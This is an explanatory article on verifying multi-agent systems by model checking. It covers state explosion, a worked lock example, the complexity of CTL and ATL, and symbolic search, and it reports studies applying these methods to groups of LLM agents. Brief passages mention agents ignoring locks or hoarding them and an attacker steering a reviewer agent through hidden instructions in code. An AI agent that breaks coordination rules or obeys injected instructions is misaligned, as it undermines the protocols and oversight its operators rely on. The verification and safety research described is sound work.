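# Verifying systems of many agents: why the cost explodes and how to reduce it

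## What it means to verify a system of agents exhaustively

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that share an environment and choose their own actions. The agents may be warehouse robots, computers on a network, or programs that edit the same files. Verifying the system means establishing that it has a stated property, for instance that two robots never drive into the same aisle at once. Exhaustive verification covers every situation the agents can bring about, however unlikely, and is usually automated by model checking. An engineer writes a precise description of the system, called the model, and a program called the model checker searches everything the model can do for a violation of the property. In *Turing Lecture*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, who founded the field in 1981, name its main obstacle as state explosion, the exponential growth in the number of situations to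 search as the number of agents increases. Much of the research since then has gone into coping with that growth.

In many recent systems the agents are AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the actions, such as running a command or sending a message. (A language model is not the kind of model that a model checker searches.) People run AI agents in groups because one agent does one thing at a time, and because separate agents can specialise, with one fixing bugs while another maintains the documentation. Carlini gave both reasons in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* in February 2026, after 16 agents had written a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into machine code. Each agent claimed its task by writing a small file into a shared folder, so that two agents wouldn't work on the same task. Programmers call such a claim a lock, and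 while one agent holds it, the others must not take that task.

### The lock example

A lock also makes a good first example for verification, because the two-agent case is small enough to check by hand. Take n agents and one shared lock. At any moment each agent is idle, waiting or working, and the lock is free or held. The rules are:

- An idle agent may start waiting.
- A waiting agent may take the lock if it is free, and then it works.
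- A working agent releases the lock and becomes idle.

An agent finds the lock free and takes it in one indivisible step. At the start, all agents are idle and the lock is free. We want to verify that no two agents ever work at once, a property called mutual exclusion.

An agent's local state is everything in the model that describes that agent at one moment, which here is one of the three words. The joint state consists of every agent's local state and the state of whatever the agents share, which here is the lock. A transition is a single step from one joint state to another under the rules.

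With two agents there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 conceivable joint states. Baier and Katoen (2008) work through this case in *Principles of Model Checking*, a standard textbook, and find that only eight are reachable, meaning that some sequence of transitions leads to them from the start. In the drawing below, each entry lists the states of agent 1, agent 2 and the lock, in that order, and each line is a transition from the upper joint state to the lower one.

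```
                     A: idle, idle, free
                    /                   \
      B: waiting, idle, free      C: idle, waiting, free
         /              \            /              \
D: working, idle,    E: waiting, waiting,    F: idle, working,
   held                 free                    held
         \              /            \              /
      G: working, waiting, held   H: waiting, working, held

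Releasing the lock leads back up:  D to A,  F to A,  G to C,  H to B
```

Ten conceivable joint states are missing. In eight of them, the lock's state doesn't match what the agents are doing, such as when the lock is held while both agents are idle. In the other two, both agents are working. No path leads to either of those two states, so two agents that follow these rules never work at the same time.

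### How the search works

Nobody hands the model checker this drawing. The program starts from the rules and the initial joint state and builds the drawing as it goes. In the version that Baier and Katoen set out, it keeps a list of every joint state it has met, along with a trail of the joint states that lead from the start to its current position. Leaving aside some bookkeeping, the routine is this:

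1. Take the joint state at the end of the trail and work out from the rules which joint states can come next.
2. If one of them is new, check it against the property, add it to the list and the trail, and continue from there.
3. If none of them is new, step back one place along the trail.
4. Stop when the trail is empty or when a joint state violates the property.

On the lock example, the search might visit A, B, D, G, C, E and H in that order. The only transition from H leads to B, which is already on the list, so the program backs up through E to C and finds F. It finds nothing new after that, so it backs up to A and stops, having found eight joint states and followed 14 transitions. The agents could go on taking and releasing the lock forever, but the search ends because the model has finitely many joint states and the program never explores one twice. The running time is roughly proportional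 to the number of reachable joint states and transitions, so the search is quick on a small model. Larger models are difficult almost entirely because of how many joint states they have.

When the search finds a violation, the path it followed shows step by step how the system got there. This path is called a counterexample, and Clarke and colleagues report that some people use model checking only to find counterexamples.

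A small change to the lock can let both agents work at once. Suppose a programmer splits the second rule, so that a waiting agent checks the lock in one step and takes it in the next. Baier and Katoen point out that mutual exclusion then fails. While both agents are waiting, agent 1 finds the lock free, but before it takes the lock, agent 2 also finds it free. Agent 1 takes the lock and starts working, and agent 2 does the same because it relies on its earlier check. Each agent's instructions look reasonable when read alone, and the fault appears only when their steps happen in a particular order.

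### Safety and liveness

Mutual exclusion is a safety property, a statement that something bad never happens. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguished such properties from liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens. For the lock, the natural liveness property is that every waiting agent eventually works. Engineers usually want both kinds, because a system can often meet a safety property by doing nothing, as when agents satisfy mutual exclusion by staying idle forever.

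A finite run is enough to expose a safety violation. To check mutual exclusion, the model checker only needs to inspect each joint state on its own, but other safety properties depend on history. For example, to check that a cash machine never pays out before the customer has entered a correct PIN, the checker must account for what happened earlier in the run.

A counterexample to a liveness property is a loop that the system can repeat forever. A finite run is not enough, because an agent that has waited for a thousand steps might still get the lock on the next one. The lock example contains such a loop. It starts at C, with agent 2 waiting. Agent 1 starts waiting too (E), takes the lock (G), releases it (C), and begins again, while agent 2 keeps waiting. So the lock in the drawing is safe, but it allows one agent to starve.

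An engineer can exclude that loop by adding a fairness assumption, which rules out runs that seem unrealistic. Here it would be enough to assume that a working agent always releases the lock eventually, and that an agent that repeatedly finds the lock free eventually takes it. Real agents may not behave that way. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes how AI agents at the software company Cursor coordinated through a shared file with a lock on it. Some kept the lock too long, and some never released it. Even when the locking worked properly, twenty agents did about as much work as two or three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting. That slowdown violates neither property. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so an engineer who needs one has to write it into the property.

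### Model checking and testing

Testing runs the real system on a selection of inputs and compares what happens with what should happen. With several agents, the tests always cover only a tiny part of the system's possible behavior. Lamport observed that processes running at their own pace can produce an enormous number of execution sequences, which makes exhaustive testing infeasible. A tester could run the faulty lock thousands of times without seeing it fail, because it fails only when agent 2 looks at the lock in the brief gap between agent 1 looking at it and taking it. A model checker finds this failure however brief the gap is, because it searches every path through the model, including the one where the steps happen in that order.

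This difference mattered for the software of Deep Space 1, a NASA spacecraft launched in 1998. Baier and Katoen report that model checking found five previously unknown errors in one module. Testing missed a bug identical to one that model checking had found. The bug caused a deadlock, a state in which no part of the program can proceed, while the craft was 96 million kilometres from Earth.

Testing has the advantage of exercising the actual system. A model checker examines a description of the system, so its verdict is only as good as that description, and it covers only the properties that somebody thought to state. Lin mentions agents that updated the shared file without taking the lock. Such an agent breaks the rules from which the eight joint states follow, so the proof of mutual exclusion does not apply to it. The possibility that agents will break the modeled rules is probably the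 most serious limit on model checking for AI agents, because those rules are usually only instructions to the language model, unless other software enforces them.

### Steps in turn and steps at once

The drawing assumes that only one agent moves in each transition. An interleaving is one possible order in which the separate steps of several agents occur, and a model of this kind allows every interleaving. Lamport describes execution the same way, as repeatedly picking any process and letting it take one step.

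An interleaving model puts steps in sequence, but it can still represent agents that act at the same time. If one agent adds 1 to a number x while another subtracts 2 from a different number y, the result is the same whether the steps happen together or in either order, so the model can put either one first. Order can matter when both steps use the same variable. Starting from 3, doubling and then adding 1 gives 7, while adding 1 and then doubling gives 8. An interleaving model correctly includes both outcomes, provided that each step is indivisible in the real system. The faulty lock shows what happens when an engineer models as one step something that the real system does in two.

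In other systems, every agent moves at each tick of a common clock, as the parts of a computer chip do. Each transition then carries a joint action, made up of one action from each agent. If the lock example worked this way, both agents could start waiting at once and go from A to E in one transition. In E, both could try to take the free lock in the same step, and the three rules do not determine which one gets it. The engineer would have to add a rule, and if that rule let both succeed, the search would find two agents working at once. The lock example avoids this problem because it uses interleaving, but the same plain-language rules can be safe under one kind of step and unsafe under the other.

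### A fixed group and an agent template

The search over eight joint states covers only two agents. It proves nothing about three, because a third agent adds joint states that the search did not cover. We could repeat the search for three agents and then for four, with more joint states each time, but there would always be a larger group left to check.

The rules do not fix the number of agents. They form an agent template, one description of behaviour from which an engineer can create any number of identical agents. Verifying a fixed group means choosing the number of agents, n, and searching that one system. Verifying the template means proving the property for every n, which is a claim about infinitely many systems. Baier and Katoen list this among the weaknesses of model checking, which in general cannot handle systems with an arbitrary number of components. Emerson, in the lecture by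 Clarke and colleagues, is more hopeful and notes that in many situations the question for all sizes reduces to checking one system of a fixed size. No method works for every template, but some kinds of template allow this reduction. The difference between verifying a fixed group and verifying the template matters to anyone who runs AI agents, because adding an agent may only require starting another copy of a program, and a proof for sixteen agents does not cover a system of seventeen.

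## Estimating the cost: states, actions and orderings

The lock example has 589,824 reachable joint states with 16 agents and 1,245,184 with 17. Each additional agent more than doubles the number of states to search. An engineer can calculate figures like these before building a full model to judge whether an exhaustive search is feasible. Three things grow with the number of agents: the joint states, the joint actions available in each state, and the orders in which the agents can take their steps. They grow at different rates, so it helps to compute them separately.

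### Joint states

If each of n agents has k local states and whatever they share has s states, the system has at most s × kⁿ states. The rules usually make many of these unreachable. For the lock, the bound is 2 × 3ⁿ.

With n agents, the lock has exactly (n + 2) × 2ⁿ⁻¹ joint states. While the lock is free, each agent is either idle or waiting, which gives 2ⁿ states. While it is held, one of the n agents is working and each of the others is idle or waiting, which gives another n × 2ⁿ⁻¹. For two agents the total is eight, as in the drawing. The search times below assume a computer that handles a million joint states per second.

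| Agents | Upper bound | Reachable joint states | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 8 | negligible |
| 10 | 118,098 | 6,144 | 6 milliseconds |
| 20 | 7.0 billion | 11.5 million | 12 seconds |
| 30 | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 17 billion | 5 hours |
| 100 | 1.0 × 10⁴⁸ | 6.5 × 10³¹ | 2 × 10¹⁸ years |

At 20 agents the upper bound is about 600 times too high, so it is a poor guide to the size of a particular search. But the number of reachable states also grows exponentially, because each new agent can be idle or waiting whatever the others are doing. Faster hardware therefore helps very little. If one computer can just handle 20 agents, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only 29 in the same time.

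The number of local states matters as much as the number of agents. Adding one yes-or-no variable to each agent doubles k, which multiplies the bound by 2ⁿ, or 1,024 for ten agents. This is a problem for AI agents, because a language model's next action depends on the text it has read. Even a 20-letter note has about 2 × 10²⁸ possible values, so no search can cover a verification model that stores the agents' text word for word.

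### Joint actions

When all n agents act at the same tick and each chooses one of m actions, every joint state has mⁿ joint actions. Bulling, Dix and Jamroga give a small example in *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability*, in which two robots on opposite sides of a carriage push it around a circle with three positions. Each robot either pushes or waits. If only one pushes, the carriage moves one position in the direction of the push. Otherwise it stays put. The model has three joint states with four joint actions in each, so it has 12 transitions.

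If there are ten robots on each side and the side with more pushing robots wins, there are still only three joint states. But each state has 2²⁰ joint actions, so the model has over three million transitions. Counting only the joint states would therefore miss this kind of growth.

An interleaving model avoids the exponential growth in joint actions because only one agent moves at a time, so at most m × n transitions leave each joint state. For ten agents with five actions each, the limit is 50 transitions per state, compared with almost ten million joint actions when all the agents move at once. The lock with 20 agents has about 131 million transitions in total, or roughly 11 for each reachable joint state.

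### Orderings

The number of possible interleavings also grows rapidly with the number of agents. Suppose each of n agents takes three steps. The 3n steps can be arranged in (3n)! ways, but each agent's steps must stay in sequence. Only one of the six possible orders of an agent's three steps is therefore valid, so the total is divided by six for each agent, giving (3n)!/6ⁿ interleavings. That is 20 for two agents, about 168 million for five, and about 4 × 10²⁴ for ten.

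A model checker explores each joint state at most once, so it doesn't have to follow each of these orders separately. If five agents take three steps each and don't affect one another, each agent has completed zero, one, two or three steps at any point. There are therefore 4⁵ = 1,024 joint states, and all 168 million orders are paths through them.

The saving disappears if the joint state records the order of events. Suppose five AI agents each post three messages to a shared conversation. Every order produces a different transcript, so a model that includes the full transcript has at least 168 million joint states after the last message. If the model keeps only what the property depends on, such as whether an agent has approved a change, most of those orders lead to the same joint states again.

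### What the complexity results measure

Published complexity results for model checking range from linear to exponential, mostly because they use different definitions of the input.

A model checker can take as input an explicit model, which is a complete list of joint states and transitions. Computation tree logic (CTL) is a common language for stating properties of such a model, for example that no path leads to two agents working at once. Checking a CTL property takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the property. This scales well with the size of the model, but the model for 20 agents and a lock already has 131 million transitions.

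Engineers write a description of each component instead of that list, and the total length of the descriptions grows only in proportion to the number of components. *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Branching-Time Model Checking* (Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper, 2000) shows that CTL model checking is PSPACE-complete in the size of these descriptions. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. The known methods for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case.

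The proof by Kupferman and colleagues simulates a computer with a group of processes. It starts from a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, and creates one process for each cell. A process's local state is the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is currently at that cell, the machine's own internal state. Neighbouring processes take a joint step whenever the machine moves from one cell to the next. Together, the processes carry out the machine's computation, and they can reach a certain kind of joint state exactly when the machine accepts its input. A fast checker for groups of simple processes could therefore determine the result of any computation that fits in that many cells.

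According to the same work, however, a checker in principle needs only memory polynomial in the length of the descriptions, if it recomputes intermediate results whenever it needs them. Kupferman and colleagues add that a practical checker has to give up some of this saving and store results.

These are worst-case results, and the lock is far from the worst case. Mutual exclusion holds for any number of agents because the lock is held whenever an agent is working, and an agent can start working only if the lock is free. PSPACE-completeness makes it implausible that any method is fast on every system, but a method may still be fast on a particular system by exploiting some regularity in it. The PSPACE-completeness result also applies only to a fixed group of agents, not to an agent template.

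### What a coalition can force

While CTL describes what can or must happen, alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced in 1997, describes what agents can bring about. An ATL formula expresses that the members of a coalition, which can be any group of the agents, have strategies that guarantee some outcome whatever the other agents do. With one robot on each side of the carriage, robot 1 cannot force the carriage into position 1, since the carriage stays put whenever robot 2 does the same as robot 1. But if the carriage starts in position 0, robot 1 can keep it out of position 1 forever by waiting when it is in position 0 and pushing when it is in position 2. For AI agents, we might ask whether two compromised agents could together keep a third from ever getting the lock.

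The standard algorithm works backwards. To find out whether a coalition can always avoid something bad, it starts with the set of all joint states that are not bad. It then removes every state where no choice of actions by the coalition guarantees that the system stays in the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. If the initial state is still in the set, the coalition has a winning strategy. The running time is proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula, so people often call ATL model checking linear.

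In *Do Agents Make Model Checking Explode (Computationally)?* (2005), Jamroga and Dix pointed out that the size of the model itself is usually exponential in the number of agents. With S joint states, n agents and m actions per agent, there can be S × mⁿ transitions. In the carriage example with 20 robots, three joint states produce three million transitions, and the algorithm's running time is linear in the number of transitions.

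A compact rule can describe the transitions without listing them. For example, "the side with more pushing robots wins" is short even for a thousand robots. Jamroga and Dix found that when the input consists of the joint states, the agents and such a rule, the problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᴾ. A typical problem in this class is to decide whether one side has a choice that works against every reply by the other. Jamroga and Dix placed the problem in the lower class NP for alternating transition systems, a different kind of model in which each action is a set of acceptable next states. NP contains problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly.

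Those two answers were too low for ATL as a whole. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*, by Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby, traced the error to the treatment of "not". The 2005 algorithm assumed that if one agent cannot force an outcome, the other can prevent it. This fails when, for example, two agents each show heads or tails at the same moment, because neither can force a match or a mismatch. The paper proved that the problem is Δ₃ᴾ-complete with a compact rule and Δ₂ᴾ-complete for alternating transition systems. These classes allow an algorithm to ask many Σ₂ᴾ or NP questions, respectively, and to use or reverse each answer before asking the next.

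Jamroga and Dix have since added a warning to the 2005 paper that its bounds hold only for "Positive ATL", in which "not" may apply only to basic facts about a state. Their follow-up, *Model Checking Abilities of Agents*, gives the corrected classes. The original observation about the size of the model still holds, and the correction makes little practical difference to cost estimates, since the known algorithms take exponential time under either pair of bounds.

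Real tools don't list the joint states either. They read a short program for each agent, written with variables. *On the Complexity of Practical ATL Model Checking*, by van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge, shows that model checking is EXPTIME-complete for a simplified version of the input language of Mocha, a model checker for ATL. That is worse than the PSPACE result for CTL, because EXPTIME-complete problems provably need exponential time in the worst case. The table below compares these results, with one entry for CTL that Bulling and colleagues proved.

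| What the input contains | CTL: what can happen | ATL: what a coalition can force |
|---|---|---|
| Every joint state and transition | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Every joint state, and a compact rule for joint actions | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | Δ₃ᴾ-complete |
| A description of each component | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for verifying AI agents and includes a table of how the complexity grows with the number of agents. The entry for ATL with perfect information, where every agent sees the whole joint state, is "Polynomial". This is wrong if the number of agents varies. The accompanying text correctly gives the complexity as polynomial in the size of the game structure, which can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Another row of the table lists CTL for several composed agents as PSPACE-complete.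 ATL can express everything that CTL can, so it cannot be easier to check on the same input. The two rows measure complexity against different inputs, and a reader who compares them would wrongly conclude that questions about coalitions are easier to check.

### Agents that see only part of the system

Real agents rarely see the whole joint state. Under imperfect information, a strategy must choose the same action in any two situations that look the same to the agent. How hard it is to check ATL properties then depends on what the agents can remember.

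If each choice depends only on what the agent currently sees, a model checker can still answer every question. Bulling and colleagues report that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the system is described by its components, a lower complexity than for agents that see everything. The complexity is lower because agents who see less have far fewer strategies for the checker to consider.

The other case is perfect recall, in which an agent's choice may depend on everything it has seen so far. Memory can make a coalition stronger. Suppose each of the two robots confuses a different pair of carriage positions. They can bring the carriage to a chosen position and keep it there only if they have memory. One robot pushes while the other waits for three steps, after which both know where the carriage is.

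With both imperfect information and perfect recall, ATL model checking is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer every such question correctly. Researchers repeated this claim for years based on an unpublished argument, until *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) gave a proof. The proof needs only three agents, two of them in a coalition. The third agent's choices create many possible histories, each representing one cell of a Turing machine's tape. Some neighbouring histories look identical to the first agent and others to the second. Each agent must act the same way in histories it cannot tell apart, and this carries information from one cell to the next. The coalition can avoid an error forever exactly when the machine never halts, which no algorithm can decide for every machine. The model has finitely many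 joint states, so state explosion does not cause the undecidability.

Dantas and colleagues list ATL with imperfect information as undecidable in their table, and add the condition of perfect recall only in the text. They call this combination the realistic case for AI agents, which do not observe each other's reasoning. That is a good reason to assume imperfect information, but it doesn't establish perfect recall. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and an agent's note files are also finite. An engineer could in principle include this memory in the local state, which would make the problem decidable again, but the number of local states would be enormous.

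Some cases with perfect recall are also decidable. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) establishes this for systems with hierarchical observation, in which we can rank the agents so that each sees at least as much as the next. To show that a coalition *cannot* force some harm, we can instead let the coalition in the model see everything. If it still has no winning strategy, then neither does the real coalition, which sees less. This can raise a false alarm, because the model may contain a strategy that the real agents could never carry out.

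### Why the number of states is not the cost

So far the search has handled joint states one at a time. A symbolic model checker instead works with whole sets of joint states, and it stores each set as a compact description of what its members have in common. *Symbolic Model Checking: 10²⁰ States and Beyond* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992) describes this method, which avoids the usual list or table of states.

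The description is usually a binary decision diagram, a flowchart of yes-or-no tests on the model's variables. The tests come in the same order on every path, and each path ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". The program keeps only one copy of any identical parts and leaves out any test whose answer makes no difference.

The lock shows how much this can save. Give each agent two variables, one for whether it is working and one for whether it is waiting, and add one variable for whether the lock is held. The diagram for the reachable joint states tests the lock first:

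- If the lock is free, the remaining tests only check that no agent is working.
- If the lock is held, the tests go through the agents until they find one that is working. After that they only check that nobody else is, and the diagram already has a part that does this.

The whole diagram needs 3n + 1 tests. For 100 agents, 301 tests describe all 6.5 × 10³¹ reachable joint states.

The search also works on sets. It starts with the set containing only the initial joint state, repeatedly adds every joint state the system can reach in one more step, and stops when the set no longer grows. For 100 agents and a lock, it finds the last new joint states after 101 rounds. The intermediate sets need larger diagrams than the final one because they depend on how many agents have left the idle state, but thousands of tests are enough. This makes the search practical, compared with the 2 × 10¹⁸ years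 estimated in the table above.

A diagram stays small when the earlier answers affect the later tests in only a few ways. In the lock example, the later tests depend only on whether a working agent has already been found. The order of the tests can greatly change the diagram's size. For 20 pairs of agents in which both members of a pair always hold the same bit, a diagram that tests the pairs one after another needs 60 tests. If it tests the first member of every pair before any of the second members, it needs a separate branch for each of the more than one million combinations of 20 bits.

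Other sets of states are harder to compress. Suppose 20 agents have each claimed a different one of 20 tasks, much as Carlini's agents did. A diagram that goes through the agents one by one has to distinguish every possible set of tasks already taken. After ten agents there are 184,756 such sets, and this number also grows exponentially with the number of agents and tasks. When agents' data depend on one another in less orderly ways, a diagram can have almost nothing to merge, and the symbolic method may then use more memory than a plain list.

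An engineer therefore can't tell from the number of joint states whether a symbolic search will succeed. A quick way to estimate this is to run the checker with three, four and then five agents and watch how fast the largest diagram grows. If it gains a similar number of tests with each new agent, the checker may be able to handle a much larger group. If it doubles each time, the explosion will still occur under the symbolic method, only with more agents.

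## Writing a checkable model of AI agents

Before running any of these searches, an engineer needs a description of each agent with a manageable number of local states. The language model inside an AI agent has too many, because its next action depends on its context, which is all the text currently available to it and can run to hundreds of pages. Even a 20-letter note has too many possible values to search, so no program could cover every possible context.

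The output is also random. A language model usually draws each word from a list of likely ones, so the same context can lead to an approval in one run and a rejection in the next. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) notes that even always picking the most likely word doesn't make the output fully repeatable. The agent's surroundings also change. Agents write notes that other agents read later, and a tool that was available when an agent planned an action may be gone by the time the agent acts.

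### Letting the language model choose freely

The usual solution is to leave the language model out and model only the coordination rules exactly, such as who may send which message to whom and who may take which lock. Wherever the language model would decide, the verification model allows every permitted option, and the model checker follows all of them. Computer scientists call this a nondeterministic choice. The lock example already contains one, because an idle agent may start waiting and the rules don't determine when or why.

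Suppose a reviewer agent reads a proposed code change and either approves it or asks for a revision. The real agent's verdict depends on the code, its instructions and the conversation so far. In the verification model, the reviewer needs only a few local states, such as "waiting for a change" and "reading", with two transitions out of "reading", one for each verdict. If the checker finds no violation, the property holds whatever the reviewer decides. The proof stays valid if someone replaces the language model. It also holds if an attacker controls the verdict by hiding instructions in the code, provided that the agent still does only what the verification model permits.

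But the proof doesn't show whether the verdicts are any good. A reviewer that approves everything satisfies the same coordination properties as a careful one. The checker may also report a counterexample in which the reviewer rejects the same change fifty times, without estimating how likely that is. Liveness properties are a particular problem. For example, "every change eventually gets approved" is false in this model because the reviewer may ask for revisions forever. A fairness assumption would exclude that case, but it would require assuming something about the language model, which the free choice was meant to avoid.

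The engineer must also decide how much detail to keep. *AgentVerify* (2026), a framework for checking the safety of AI agents, treats the language model as a nondeterministic part of a finite-state machine. The software that runs the agent reports each event, such as a tool call, and the framework maps it to one of about 120 states. Dividing the states too finely produces too many to check, but making them too coarse leaves some properties impossible to express. For example, if every tool call led to the same state, the model could not express a rule that requires human approval for deleting files but not for reading them. While 120 states are manageable for one agent, five such agents could have up to 25 billion joint states, so a model of a group usually has to be coarser.

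*AgentVerify* compared the finite-state approach with verifying the language model's outputs directly. The finite-state approach was right in 87% of 15 scenarios, and direct verification in 13%. Since the verdicts were yes or no, 13% is worse than guessing, so the result may reflect a poor verifier more than a limit of direct verification. The tests also covered only recorded runs, not everything the agent could have done.

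### TraceFix: from a task description to a checked protocol

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, built a pipeline that applies the free-choice idea to groups of AI agents. Normally an engineer models a system that already exists. Here, a language model writes the verification model first, and the agents then receive it as their instructions. The pipeline works as follows:

1. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads a task description in plain English. It lists the agents, the locks and other shared resources, and the channels on which agents may send messages. Each channel has a direction and a fixed set of message labels.
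2. The language model writes a short program for each agent in PlusCal, a language that looks much like ordinary pseudocode. The program sets out when the agent sends and receives messages and when it takes and releases locks. An "either/or" statement marks each point where the agent will decide for itself.
3. A translator turns these programs into TLA+, a language for describing systems as states and transitions, and the model checker TLC searches all the reachable joint states.
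4. If TLC finds a violation, the language model uses the counterexample to repair the programs, and TLC searches again.
5. Once the protocol passes, each agent receives its own program as part of its instructions. While the agents work, a monitor rejects any message or lock request that doesn't fit the list from step 1.

TLC checks that no two agents hold the same lock, that the agents never deadlock, that no lock is still held at the end, and that no message remains unread. These are all safety properties. Xia and colleagues did not check liveness, because a reviewer that keeps rejecting work may be behaving correctly. To keep the search finite, they limit each channel to three messages by default. TLC reports an error if a channel exceeds its limit, so the limit does not silently hide any behaviour.

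They tested the pipeline on 48 tasks with three to seven agents, such as writing a survey paper, sharing laboratory instruments and releasing software. Each of the 16 scenarios had an easy, a medium and a hard version. The first protocol passed the check in 87.5% of the easy tasks, 75% of the medium ones and 25% of the hard ones. The other 18 protocols all passed after one to four repairs. On average, producing a checked protocol took about ten minutes and cost $4.33.

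Twenty of the 29 repairs dealt with deadlocks, five with checks that ran out of time, three with syntax errors and one with unread messages. The nine tasks that used locks but no messages all passed on the first attempt. The language model reliably produced the textbook solution, in which every agent takes its locks in alphabetical order, so agents can't wait for each other in a circle.

Most of the problems came from messages. In the hard version of the survey-paper task, four researchers request figures from a data analyst and send their sections to a reviewer, while an editor assembles the paper. TLC found a deadlock after 97 steps. The reviewer asked one researcher for a revision, and that researcher requested new figures from the analyst, but the analyst had stopped after serving each researcher once. The researcher was waiting for the figures, the reviewer for the researcher, and the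 editor for the reviewer. In the repaired protocol, the analyst keeps working until every researcher reports being done. After a similar repair to the reviewer, TLC searched 7.7 million joint states and found no violation.

Seven other deadlocks came from misusing free choice. An agent that could receive a message from either of two other agents first chose which one to listen to, then waited forever if only the other one sent a message. Free choice is suitable for the agent's own decisions, but the agent doesn't control which message arrives first. The repair made the branch depend on which message had arrived.

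### From seven agents to twenty

The protocols that passed had between 30 and 7.7 million joint states. TLC checked most of them in under one second. The three slowest checks took 45 to 57 seconds, and all three were for models with more than two million states, although Xia and colleagues conclude that checking time does not track the number of states.

The 60-second figure also excludes checks that ran out of time. Repairs for those checks either lowered the limit on messages in a channel or simplified how agents retry failed steps. In a follow-up test, TLC could not finish checking a seven-agent manufacturing task in 300 seconds, even with the default limit of three messages per channel. The proof for a simplified protocol is still valid, but Xia and colleagues warn that simplifying can remove behaviour the original task required.

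The tasks that use only locks make growth easy to measure, because each additional agent comes with one additional lock. In two of the three lock-only scenarios, the number of joint states rose from 525 with three agents to 33,000 with five and 2.1 million with seven. Adding two agents and two locks multiplies the count by about 63, so adding one of each multiplies it by about 8. The figures for larger sizes in the table below are extrapolations that assume this growth continues and TLC keeps searching about 37,000 joint states per second, its speed on one of the seven-agent tasks.

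| Agents and locks | Joint states | Basis | Search time at this speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 525 | counted | negligible |
| 5 | 33,000 | counted | 1 second |
| 7 | 2.1 million | counted | 57 seconds |
| 10 | 1.1 billion | extrapolated | 8 hours |
| 20 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | extrapolated | 1 million years |

In the single-lock example, each extra agent only slightly more than doubled the number of states. The number grows much faster here, even though the language models contribute only their free choices. The third lock-only scenario is the dining philosophers, a classic puzzle in which each agent needs two locks, one shared with each neighbour. Its number of joint states grows about sevenfold with each agent, which would give roughly 10¹⁷ for 20 agents.

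When agents exchange messages, the number of agents is a much poorer guide to the number of joint states. One seven-agent task with 20 channels had 12,000 joint states, while the survey-paper task, with 17 channels, had 7.7 million. Messages can add states by arriving in different orders, but they can also remove states by making one agent wait for another. The task with 12,000 states involved updating a database before the software that depends on it, and this strict order probably kept the count low.

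### What happened when the agents ran

Xia and colleagues tested whether the checking made a difference in practice by comparing, on 15 tasks, a protocol that had passed with one that had failed. Both ran under the same monitor, for 270 runs in total. With the failed protocols, 31.1% of runs ended in deadlock or livelock, in which agents keep acting but make no progress, compared with 14.1% for those that had passed. The average share of objectives completed rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. The differences were largest when the experimenters made some tools fail, and less consistent for tasks whose first protocol had merely run out of time.

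In one of these tasks, testing missed a deadlock that TLC found. Under the failed protocol, a developer could hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, and another agent could hold the build server while waiting for the repository. This did not happen in any of the nine runs. But with two injected tool failures, agents following that protocol completed only 70.8% of their objectives, compared with 100% under the repaired version.

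A separate experiment compared four ways of running the agents on all 48 tasks, with 432 runs for each way. The agents in the table below used gpt-5-mini, a small language model.

| How the agents ran | Average share of objectives | Runs meeting all objectives | Deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked protocol, with monitor | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Protocol in the instructions only | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
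| Software handles all locks and messages | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Shared chat room, no protocol | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

If the agents had followed the checked protocol exactly, none would have deadlocked. Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining 8.8% to the monitor not enforcing the order of steps. An agent can take two permitted locks in the wrong order and cause a deadlock that the proof had excluded. The researchers suggest tracking each agent's position in its program to prevent this. That might not bring the figure to zero, because the 8.8% also includes livelocks, which TLC never checked for.

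Stricter enforcement, in which software handled all the locks and messages, also left the agents unable to adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly, and they met all their objectives in fewer than half of the runs.

When Xia and colleagues tried a weaker model, gpt-5-nano, the average share of objectives fell by about 15 percentage points in the two setups that enforced coordination and by 30 to 36 points in the other two. They credit the verified protocol with preventing much of the loss. But the agents in the second row had instructions derived from the same protocol, so this comparison mainly measures the effect of enforcement. The 15-task comparison is better evidence for the benefit of verification.

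For some tasks, the simplest solution is to use a single agent. One agent doing the work in sequence cost $0.10 per run, compared with $0.19 for a group, and required no coordination, but it took about three times as long.

### Avoiding the search altogether

TraceFix searches each protocol for deadlocks, whereas *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents a language in which it is impossible to write a protocol that deadlocks. An engineer describes the whole group's work in a single text based on message sequence charts, which are diagrams with a vertical line for each participant and an arrow for each message. Language model calls, tool calls and human decisions appear as steps with unknown results. Every branch and loop has an owner, the one agent that decides which way to go.

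A program then derives a separate program for each agent by keeping only the steps that involve that agent, which is called projection. It also adds messages in which the agent that makes a decision tells the other agents concerned what it decided. In one of the paper's examples, a planner sends a plan to an executor and sometimes to a human reviewer. The executor and reviewer both report to an orchestrator, which needs any review before the result. If the orchestrator took whichever came first, it could receive the result before the review, and the run could not finish as intended. With the added message, the orchestrator knows whether to wait for a review.

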